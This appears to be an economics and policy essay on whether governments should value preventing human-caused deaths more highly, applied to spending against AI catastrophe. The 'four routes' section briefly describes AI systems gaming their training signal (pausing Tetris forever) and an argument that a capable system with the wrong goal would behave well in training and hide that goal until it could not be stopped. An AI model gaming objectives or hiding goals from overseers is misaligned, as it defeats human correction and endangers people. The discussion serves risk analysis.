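One reply is that the people beside the river pay the same taxes as the commuters, obey the same laws and have as much to lose by dying. They therefore seem to have an equal claim to protection from death, whatever the cause. Moore and Bateman, in a British government study of how to value risks to life and health, similarly call improving social welfare a fundamental duty of government.

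Nobody can build river walls during a civil war, so a state needs order first. That is a good reason to have a police force, but not to give it the next $100 million. If protection from other people always came first, a government would have to let any number of citizens drown to prevent one murder.

Special responsibilities can justify unequal spending, but they usually depend on who is in danger rather than on what threatens them. *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* compares a railway's responsibility for its passengers with a parent's responsibility for a child. A responsible parent will protect a child from deep water as well as from bad drivers. Likewise, a railway has reason to protect its passengers from trees blown onto the line in a storm, not only from its own negligent repairs.

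### Whether policy should follow public preferences

If citizens want to pay more to prevent human-caused deaths, perhaps the government should do so. It is their money, and the standard VSL is already based on what people are willing to pay for safety. An agency that relies on people's judgment of how much safety is worth needs a reason to reject their judgment about which deaths to prevent. Some scholars go further and argue that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that includes considerations missing from experts' death counts. Sunstein partly agrees. He thinks people are right to care, for example, about whether a risk falls unfairly on the poor.

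But he thinks much of the disagreement has a less respectable source, which he calls probability neglect. When people feel strongly about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock. The table shows the median offers, and the last column shows each offer divided by the probability.

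| Outcome | Chance | Median offer | Implied price per outcome avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | 1% | $1 | $100 |
| $20 penalty | 99% | $18 | $18 |
| Electric shock | 1% | $7 | $700 |
| Electric shock | 99% | $10 | $10 |

It is unreasonable to value avoiding a shock 70 times as much when the shock is unlikely. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is also calculated by dividing willingness to pay by a change in probability, so probability neglect can inflate it for rare and frightening causes of death.

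Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". At a risk of 1 in a million, the average offer was $71 with the plain wording and $133 with the vivid wording, a ratio of almost 2. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the offers were $194 and $241, a ratio of 1.2. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences. Still, the higher ratio is about as large as the premium Viscusi found for terrorism over natural disasters, even though both groups of students were considering the same cause of death.

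Sunstein's conclusion in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) that sensible policies "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people" seems too sweeping. Probability neglect is a serious objection to valuations in money and to budgets that follow a public panic, but a weaker one to Viscusi's result, because his respondents compared numbers of deaths and did not have to think about small probabilities. People's beliefs about terrorism may also be less extreme than their fears. Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that the law students feared very severe worst cases, but that their best estimates of the risk were closer to their lowest estimates than to their highest.

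A preference counts as an error if it depends on a false belief. Cartledge cites a survey that asked people on which form of transport passengers were least likely to be hurt in an accident. More than twice as many chose cars as trains, although trains are much safer. If someone wants more money for rail safety because she thinks trains are more dangerous than cars, the government would not respect her real aims by acting on that mistake.

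Preferences can also be inconsistent. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against losses from terrorism than for insurance against losses from all causes. The second policy also covers terrorism, so the first cannot be worth more, even to someone who thinks terrorism is especially evil.

But a person may know the odds, accept that more people will drown, and still want to stop the bomber because she thinks murder is worse. Her preference is a moral judgment, not an error of either kind. The government has to assess the reasons for it, because the people who would drown did not agree to have their lives count for less.

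### The cost in lives

Anyone who supports a premium should know how many lives it could cost. Suppose the agency can always prevent flood deaths for $10 million each. With a premium of 2, it would be willing to pay up to $20 million to prevent a terrorism death. For each $100 million that it spends at that limit, it saves five people when it could have saved ten. More generally:

lives given up per $100 million = 10 × (1 − 1 ÷ premium)

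| Premium | Most the agency would pay per terrorism death prevented | Lives saved with $100 million at that price | Lives given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | $15 million | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | $20 million | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | $100 million | 1 | 9 |

An agency that spent $100 million a year in this way for ten years, with a premium of 2, would let 50 more people die than it had to. These figures are the maximum number of extra deaths at each premium. If preventing a terrorism death cost no more than preventing a flood death, the premium would cause no extra deaths.

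Sunstein expects people to give more attention to probability if they can see what is lost by neglecting it, and seeing the loss may also change how they feel about a premium. The Treasury discouraged the British rail industry from using a higher value for accidents with many deaths, for lack of evidence that passengers wanted it. According to Cartledge, people asked directly whether a given sum should prevent five deaths in one accident or ten deaths in five accidents invariably choose to save the ten.

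That question was about the size of accidents rather than their cause, and people might answer differently if the five would die in a bombing. Viscusi's ratio of almost 2 suggests that some would choose to save the five. But his respondents never compared the two causes directly, so none of them had to choose between saving five people from a bombing and saving ten from drowning.

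## What people and governments would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe

Terrorist attacks, train crashes and most floods kill at most a few thousand people at a time. Advanced AI might kill everyone, if someone uses it to make a weapon such as an engineered virus or if people lose control of a system far more capable than they are. Economists have tried to estimate what preventing such a catastrophe is worth, using the same VSL that agencies use for road safety.

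### What the standard value implies

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person:

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

This is more than the United States' annual GDP per person, about $85,000. But the money protects the rest of a person's life, so people could spread the cost over several years. If the danger will come only once, sometime in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones thinks that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works. A 1 percent risk is a cautious assumption, since the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers in a survey he cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

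Jones applies no premium for human causes. He uses the same $10 million whether a terrorist releases a virus or an AI system acts alone, and says the method would also work for asteroids. His main benchmark is the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in responding to it, though Jones admits that few people think this was the ideal amount.

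The right amount also depends on how far money can reduce the risk. Nobody has measured this, so Jones's model has to assume an answer. In the baseline case:

- the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and the danger arrives in ten years
- unlimited money could eliminate half of that risk
- one whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing

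The model then finds the best division of income between consumption and safety. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
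| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. In 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

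The model's percentages seem too high, however. Jones calculates that eliminating the whole removable part of the risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would eliminate only two thirds of that part:

benefit: 2/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.4 of a year's GDP

cost: 10 × 0.158 ≈ 1.6 years' GDP

Jones's model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the cost of safety in ten-year periods. If both were measured in years, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the baseline case, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile if the risk were above roughly 2.4 percent, or if money reduced it more effectively. The AI researchers' median estimates are above that threshold, so there may still be a case for large spending, but it depends much more on their estimates than Jones suggests.

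This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, but that figure applies the VSL to a 1 percent risk, and the studies behind the VSL typically concern risks of around 1 in 100,000, a thousand times smaller. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models an ideal planner who would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner calculate what people ought to pay if certain assumptions about the value of life are right, and do not observe what anyone actually pays.

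### What governments pay for asteroid defence

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest heavily in reducing AI risk. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life and the response to COVID-19 show how much it is willing to invest. People who stay at home in a pandemic mainly protect themselves, and a government can give its own citizens a vaccine first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. Jones also has to assume that losing all of humanity is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. Actual spending on asteroid defense offers a way to check Jones's figures, because a large asteroid could also kill everyone.

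Chevalier estimates what the United States has implicitly paid per life in four steps:

1. An asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city hits about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of landing on the United States. Together they pose a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million.
2. NASA, the American space agency, pushed a harmless asteroid off its path in a 2022 test. Chevalier guesses that its work has halved the risk, which over ten years is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000.
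3. With a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,080 deaths on average.
4. The work cost at most about $3 billion, so each death prevented cost about $0.75 million.

$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 1.2/100,000) ≈ $0.75 million

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give for a life ten years from now.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the risk NASA's work removed. If it had removed a twentieth instead of half, the cost per death prevented would be about $7.4 million and there would be no gap to explain. A low cost also doesn't prove a low willingness to pay, since the government may have paid less than it was willing to. Chevalier addresses this by assuming that each extra dollar would buy as much safety as the last, in which case a government that valued lives at $7.5 million would have kept buying. She accepts that the implied value would be higher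 if extra money achieved less.

She suggests several reasons for the low figure. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may be willing to pay a great deal but unable to judge whether the government is spending enough on such an unlikely event. Countries can also leave the cost to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

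None of these reasons depends on asteroids being natural. American counterterrorism costs vastly more per death prevented than asteroid defence, but this gap is not clear evidence of a premium for preventing human-caused deaths. Terrorists attack often and voters notice, while no asteroid has killed a city's population in living memory.

Chevalier expects some of these obstacles to be worse for AI. A country that slows its AI development gives up income, and others may respond by speeding up. The probability of disaster is also far more disputed, so voters are even less able to tell whether their government is doing enough.

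### Current spending on AI safety

Jones told Gilson in January 2026 that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but he gave no total for current spending. Chevalier reports that Congress and the President maintained funding for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. One would expect a government that placed a strong premium on preventing human-caused deaths to do the opposite, unless it thought the AI risk was small or the spending was achieving little.

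Total spending on AI safety would be hard to define, especially for companies. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer but also a better product. And when a company delays a release to run more tests, the main cost is lost sales, which don't appear in any safety budget.

Even an exact total would be weak evidence of how much governments value lives, because nobody knows how much the spending lowers the risk. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on AI safety for ten years. If this lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, it prevents 34,000 American deaths on average, at about $290,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 1 in a million, it prevents 340 deaths on average, at about $29 million each. The budget looks far too small in the first case and generous in the second.

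Private spending is an even poorer guide to what people would pay. Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so it may race ahead even if its managers would gladly pay for everyone to slow down. Jones suggests taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the proceeds on safety research.

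### Public concern about AI

Americans have become much more worried than enthusiastic about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with randomly chosen samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026) and has hardly changed since, even though AI systems have become far more capable.

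Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41 percent were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. The wording probably matters, since it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially" threaten human survival than that it will end the human race.

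Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said AI is developing too fast. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

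### Why concern is not willingness to pay

Respondents can say they are very concerned about AI, crime, cancer and the price of eggs all at once, but willingness to pay measures what they would give up to address one of them. Stated concern and willingness to pay can differ widely, as with asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of Americans thought it should be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it at all, yet the government has spent little on it.

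AI does worse when people have to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction:

| Cause | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% |

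Human causes rank first and second, but AI ranks below pandemics and asteroids. In an older poll, YouGov instead asked how concerned people were about each threat, and AI came fifth of nine, behind pandemics but ahead of asteroids. Neither poll measured which threat people think deserves more money. Someone could think an asteroid is the likelier threat and still prefer to spend on AI, because they blame someone for the AI threat or think the money would do more good there. AI has advanced quickly since these polls, so opinion may have shifted.

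*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many survey respondents would give a number when asked for the probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as a danger to humanity. Multiplying such numbers by a VSL would produce a meaningless estimate of willingness to pay.

Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about human extinction did worst.

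Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The test did not check these explanations, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The test also measured which messages people found persuasive, not how much they valued preventing each outcome. A parent may find a message about chatbots and children more persuasive because it concerns her own family, and still accept that extinction would be worse.

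Still, the result fits the researchers' earlier surveys in five countries. About 60 percent of people there were concerned about losing control of AI, but they ranked the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI also came near the bottom of Friedman's 2017 ranking for government spending.

### Surveys that mention a cost

Several polls come closer to measuring willingness to pay because their questions include a tradeoff, usually slower progress. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent of Americans would hold AI companies to independent safety standards even if that slowed progress, while 9 percent were opposed. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development.

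Other polls ask people to weigh AI regulation against competition with a rival country or against another policy. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had likely voters read a counterargument and then choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its results are close to those of the other polls.

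Delaying AI is a real sacrifice, since it could mean waiting longer for new medicines and higher incomes. But the poll questions don't specify how long the delay would be or how much each person would lose. Someone who would accept a delay of three months but not ten years counts as a supporter, as does someone who would accept either. The questions also don't specify how much the rules would reduce anyone's risk, so we can't calculate how much people would sacrifice for a given reduction.

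Jones's minimum of 1 percent of GDP comes to about $900 a year for every American. A survey could ask people whether they would pay that in extra taxes for a programme that lowered the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent over ten years. Someone who agreed, but would pay no more, would give up $9,000 in total and have a VSL of about $900,000:

$9,000 ÷ 1% = $900,000

This is less than a tenth of the standard value, even though $900 a year is a large sum for most families. A survey like this would probably produce a much lower VSL than the one Jones uses, simply because people have limited incomes. To find out whether people would pay more to prevent human-caused deaths, researchers would have to ask another group about an asteroid with the same odds and death toll, and compare the two amounts.

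### Whether people would see AI as a human cause

People build and run AI systems, so every AI catastrophe would be human-caused in the broad sense. But respondents may react differently to a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus than to a system that kills people without anyone intending it. If a self-driving car runs someone over, for example, one person may blame the company that built it, another may blame the passenger who trusted it, and a third may see it as bad luck.

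The experiment on lightning and power lines suggests that people look for someone to blame when a machine causes harm, even if the machine has no intentions. Unlike a power line, an AI system makes decisions, so people might blame the system itself. This could either increase or reduce their anger at its makers.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The difference could reflect a special horror of malice, which a premium for preventing misuse would require. But people may also think misuse is more likely, since criminals and hostile governments already exist.

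In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the five countries surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42 percent of people thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. If AI killed people by accident, for example through a loss of control, many would therefore probably blame negligence rather than misfortune. This may not make them willing to pay more beforehand to prevent such deaths, because distrust of companies can also lead people to think that the companies should bear the cost.

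DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 people how they thought the world would end, and about risks that included AI, pandemics and nuclear war. People who expected the end within their lifetimes were more willing to make sacrifices to counter such risks, while those who thought it would fulfil a supernatural prophecy were less willing. The second group may have believed that God had already decided the outcome and that their money would make no difference, which is a simpler explanation than a preference for fighting human causes.

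## Whether the premium should be applied to AI catastrophe

If a survey found that people would pay twice as much to prevent an AI catastrophe as to prevent an equally likely and equally deadly asteroid strike, a government would still need a reason to spend money in that proportion. The reason might be dread, blame, the wrong done to the victims, the need to deter future offenders, or the state's duty to protect people from one another. Which of these apply depends on how AI causes the deaths.

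### Four routes to catastrophe

Someone could deliberately use AI to make a weapon. A company could skip safety tests to save money. A system could pursue aims that nobody intended, even though its makers were careful. Or companies and countries could race each other into a disaster that they all wanted to avoid.

| Route | Dread | Blame | Wrong to the victims | Deterrence | State's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
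| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, as with any violence |
| Negligent development | Yes | Yes | Yes, in taking the risk | Yes | Yes, through regulation |
| Unintended aims | Yes | Only if someone was careless | Only if someone was careless | Only of developers | Much as with a flood |
| Competitive pressure | Yes | Spread across many parties | Disputed | Only through shared rules | Yes, to set those rules |

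Misuse is the kind of AI catastrophe most like a bombing. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. AI might supply both. Punishment would do little to deter a group like that if its members were willing to die too.

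Fines and licences deter companies more reliably than they deter cults, so deterrence is a better reason to act against corporate negligence than against cults. But a company that skips its tests wrongs everyone it endangers, whether or not anyone dies, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of the wrong, as it is with the dam owners who skip inspections.

AI systems can develop unintended aims because developers train them to produce outputs that score highly, and the scores don't capture exactly what the developers want. One program paused the game Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, but when researchers moved the coin, it still went right. Shulman and Thornley argue that a far more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until humans could no longer stop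 it. If such a system killed people even though its developers had taken every reasonable precaution, nobody would have wronged the victims. But the problem is now well known, so a developer who releases a powerful system without good evidence about its aims looks more negligent than unlucky.

Competition can lead to disaster even if most developers are cautious. Suppose five companies estimate the risk of releasing a system at 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13 percent, and each will go ahead if its own estimate is below 2 percent. The company that estimates 1 percent will release its system, although the average estimate is 6 percent. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, because the developers most likely to go ahead are those who most underestimate the danger. The company may have been honest and careful, so it's hard to say who deserves blame. Governments have a strong reason to step in, because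 only they can bind all five companies at once, but this doesn't justify valuing each death more highly.

A government has to set its budget before anyone knows which route a disaster would take. Suppose each route accounts for a quarter of the expected deaths, and only misuse and negligence deserve extra weight. Segev's judgment about the arm and the finger implied a premium of at most about 1.1 for wrongful harm, so the average premium would be at most:

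(1.1 + 1.1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.05

If Mogensen is right that wrongdoing as such gives bystanders no reason to prevent it, the average is 1.

### Risks that people impose on others

The best case for a premium is that AI developers knowingly risk other people's lives, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview for Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Laws can also change what a company does, whereas nobody imposes an asteroid on anyone and no law can change its course.

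In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-governance frameworks classify a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger mandatory precautions.

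AI developers can change their conduct, which is a good reason to regulate them and make them pay for safety but a weaker reason to value the deaths themselves more highly. A town can order a factory owner to stop endangering it without deciding that a death from the factory is worse than a death from a flood. Developers' ability to change also affects the cost of prevention, which an agency counts anyway. If inspecting AI companies costs a tenth as much per death prevented as watching for asteroids, inspections already look ten times better, and a premium for changeable conduct would count that advantage twice.

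### The same loss from a different cause

Two viruses could have identical genes even though one spread to humans from a bat and a terrorist designed the other with AI. They would kill the same people in the same way, and one vaccine would protect against both. An agency that applied a premium of 2 would value each life the vaccine saved from the terrorist's virus twice as much as each life it saved from the bat virus. Someone who would have caught the bat virus could fairly ask why her life counted for less.

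The premium may also rest on feelings that have little to do with human causation. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) describes a survey that Liu and colleagues carried out in Taiwan at the height of the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a natural virus. The answers implied a VSL of $3–12 million, roughly 1.5 to 6 times the value from an earlier survey there about deaths from lung disease caused by air pollution, much of which is human-made. The comparison is rough, because the amounts respondents would pay didn't fully reflect the size of the risk. But dread seems to have raised the value of preventing deaths from a natural threat well above that of preventing deaths from a largely human one.

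Hammitt asks whether the values people state during an epidemic reflect careful judgment or panic. The same doubt would apply to a survey taken just after a serious AI accident.

Uncertainty about the odds doesn't clearly support a premium either. People who dislike unknown odds may pay more to reduce an ambiguous risk, but Hammitt cites work by Treich showing that they won't necessarily pay more when it is also unclear whether the protection works. Much AI safety research offers this kind of uncertain protection.

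### Doubling a sum that people cannot pay

Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. A premium of 2 would double this:

1% × $10,000,000 × 2 = $200,000

CEIC's *United States Forecast* reports that the International Monetary Fund expects American GDP per person to be about $92,900 in 2026, so $200,000 is more than two years' output per person. With DOT's current figure of $14.2 million, the doubled amount is $284,000, or about three years' output. Even spread over 20 years, $200,000 would take about 11 percent of output per person each year.

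The trouble is that the VSL is a rate of exchange for small risks. Each time someone pays to remove a little more risk, she has less money left and will pay less to remove the next bit. Hammitt's formula estimates how quickly this happens:

money left = wealth ÷ (1 + r/s)^(s × VSL/wealth)

Here *r* is the cut in risk and *s* is the chance of surviving the year without it. The formula assumes that a person's VSL is proportional to her wealth and that she gets no benefit from leaving money to heirs. For someone with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 99 percent chance of surviving the year, the exponent is 0.99 × 10,000,000/60,000 = 165. To eliminate her 1 percent risk, she would accept having her wealth divided by about 5.25, which would leave her $11,400, so she would pay $48,600 rather than $100,000.

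The table shows what she would pay for risk reductions of different sizes, and what happens if a premium doubles her VSL.

| Cut in risk | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $20 million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $990 | $1,970 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,200 | $17,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $57,800 | 19% |

A premium of 2 nearly doubles what she would pay to remove a small risk, but it raises what she would pay to remove a 1 percent risk by only about a fifth, because she would then be paying almost everything she has.

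Hammitt finds even $48,600 implausible. American households with about that income spend $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food. If people's VSL falls faster as they get poorer, with an elasticity of 3 instead of 1, the formula gives $31,100, and doubling the VSL raises this to $38,300. Hammitt also suggests that people may set aside a fixed share of their income for safety. Someone already spending that share would pay nothing extra, no matter how much she hated the cause of the danger.

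The same problem arises for countries. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, put the American VSL at 156 times income per person. Multiplying that by the population would value preventing an otherwise certain extinction at 156 years of national income, or 312 years with a premium of 2. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, avoid this by asking what share of its consumption a society would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe, which can't exceed 100 percent. They find that averting major pandemics is worth more than 10 percent. They also show that a society can't value each catastrophe separately, because what it gives up to prevent one affects what it would give up to prevent another.

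Consent makes a much bigger difference to these sums than a premium does. If people have a right not to be endangered, the relevant amount is what they would demand to accept a risk, and their wealth does not limit that amount. Hammitt's formula also applies to increases in risk. The woman with $60,000 would want about $260,000 to accept an extra 1 percent risk of dying, over five times what she would pay to remove a risk of that size. With an elasticity of 3, no sum would be enough. Compensating 340 million Americans at $260,000 each would cost about $88 trillion, or nearly three years of US GDP.

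This may be the strongest reason to treat AI differently from an asteroid, because it holds developers to a far higher standard before they expose people to danger. But it depends on who imposes the risk and who has to accept it, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next $1 billion on AI safety or asteroid defence. In both cases, taxpayers would be paying to reduce a risk.

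### What the standard value already includes

An agency that wants to apply a premium also has to decide what to multiply. The standard American value comes mainly from wages in dangerous jobs, so most of the deaths behind it are already human-caused. A worker who demands higher pay for a dangerous job may already be charging extra because her employer is exposing her to the danger for profit. If so, doubling the standard value for AI counts the human cause twice. (Workers at least choose their jobs, so the standard value may still leave out part of what people would pay to avoid risks they haven't chosen.)

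Viscusi's ratio of almost 2 may also be a discount for natural disasters rather than a premium, since his respondents valued preventing terrorism and traffic deaths about equally. An agency that starts from $14.2 million therefore has three options for AI and asteroids:

| Policy | Death from AI | Death from an asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Premium for human causes | $28.4 million | $14.2 million |
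| Discount for natural causes | $14.2 million | $7.1 million |

The last two policies have the same ratio, but the premium justifies spending more on AI while the discount justifies spending less on asteroids. The discount fits Viscusi's survey better, but it is hard to defend. People may feel less sympathy for someone who chose to build a house on a hurricane-prone coast, but asteroid victims would have made no such choice.

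Other surveys suggest a discount for catastrophes of every kind. Hammitt reports that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 studies in which people chose between risks to life and almost always preferred the more catastrophic one. For example, they might prefer a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths to ten certain deaths, although the expected number is the same. If that preference should guide policy, an agency might have to place a lower value on preventing a death in an AI catastrophe than on preventing a death on the road.

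The evidence for doubling is also thinner for AI than it was for children. According to the Federal Register, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's doubled value for children depended on four surveys of dissimilar groups, including parents in Milan and Orlando. When the commission withdrew that value, it said it could still give children special attention without putting a "thumb on the benefit-cost scale". A government could likewise give AI safety priority openly and explain why, without changing the value it assigns to preventing a death.

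### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Supporters of more spending on AI safety may not need a premium. Shulman and Thornley make a case for preventing catastrophes that relies on standard American values and gives no extra weight to human causes:

1. Over ten years, the United States could fund a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters for less than $400 billion. Most of this would go on pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI.
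2. The measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Each of 330 million Americans would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
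5. The benefits might come only after ten years. Discounting them by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefits are therefore at least 1.6 times the costs. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which raises the ratio to over 5. If they also use the department's central value for 2021 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio rises to over 20.

The claim that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 points is an untestable judgment, but the calculation shows that a premium would make little difference. At $7 million per life and a 7 percent discount rate, the measures break even if they cut the risk by about 0.062 points, or by 0.031 points with a premium of 2. The premium changes whether the measures are worth their cost only if the true reduction lies between those two figures. Replacing the $7 million with the current $14.2 million has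 about the same effect as a premium of 2, and doesn't require a theory about human causes.

A premium could make the measures worth their cost under one less favorable assumption. Health economists often value each year of healthy life instead of each death prevented. At $100,000 a year, the benefits come to $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite, they would be only $206 billion, and a premium that doubled them would raise them above the cost. But Shulman and Thornley point out that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and that updating it for inflation and growth would more than double it. It would make more sense to correct the old figure than to offset it with a premium.

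They do suggest that preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worth more than preventing a traffic death, because those are worse ways to die. A natural plague can be just as painful, so this is not a premium for human causes.

They also argue that agencies should count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. In 2012 the US Department of Justice estimated Americans' willingness to pay to prevent rape and used the result to justify rules for prisons. By the same reasoning, if citizens would pay to stop companies from recklessly endangering the world, an agency could count that as a benefit. At $5 a year per American, the benefit would be $1.65 billion a year. This fixed sum for preventing a wrong fits the evidence on outrage better than a multiplier on every death.

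### When a factor of two could change a ranking

A premium changes which of two programmes an agency should fund first only if the one against human causes costs more per death prevented, but not too much more:

1 < cost per human-caused death prevented ÷ cost per natural death prevented < premium

With a premium of 2, AI safety would rank above asteroid defence if it cost 1.5 times as much per death prevented, but not if it cost three times as much. If it cost less than asteroid defence, it would rank higher even without the premium.

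Estimates of the risk from AI vary by more than a factor of two. IDM reports that forecasters in one tournament gave AI about a 3 percent chance of wiping out humanity this century. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over the next century. Some of the gap exists because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40 percent of the experts saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people. How much any measure would reduce the risk is even less certain.

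If the ratio of costs could be anything from 1/100 to 100, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that it lies between 1 and 2 is log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent. Research into what reduces the risk would therefore improve most decisions more than settling the premium would. An unjustified premium would still do harm despite this uncertainty, because it would push every close decision in the same direction.

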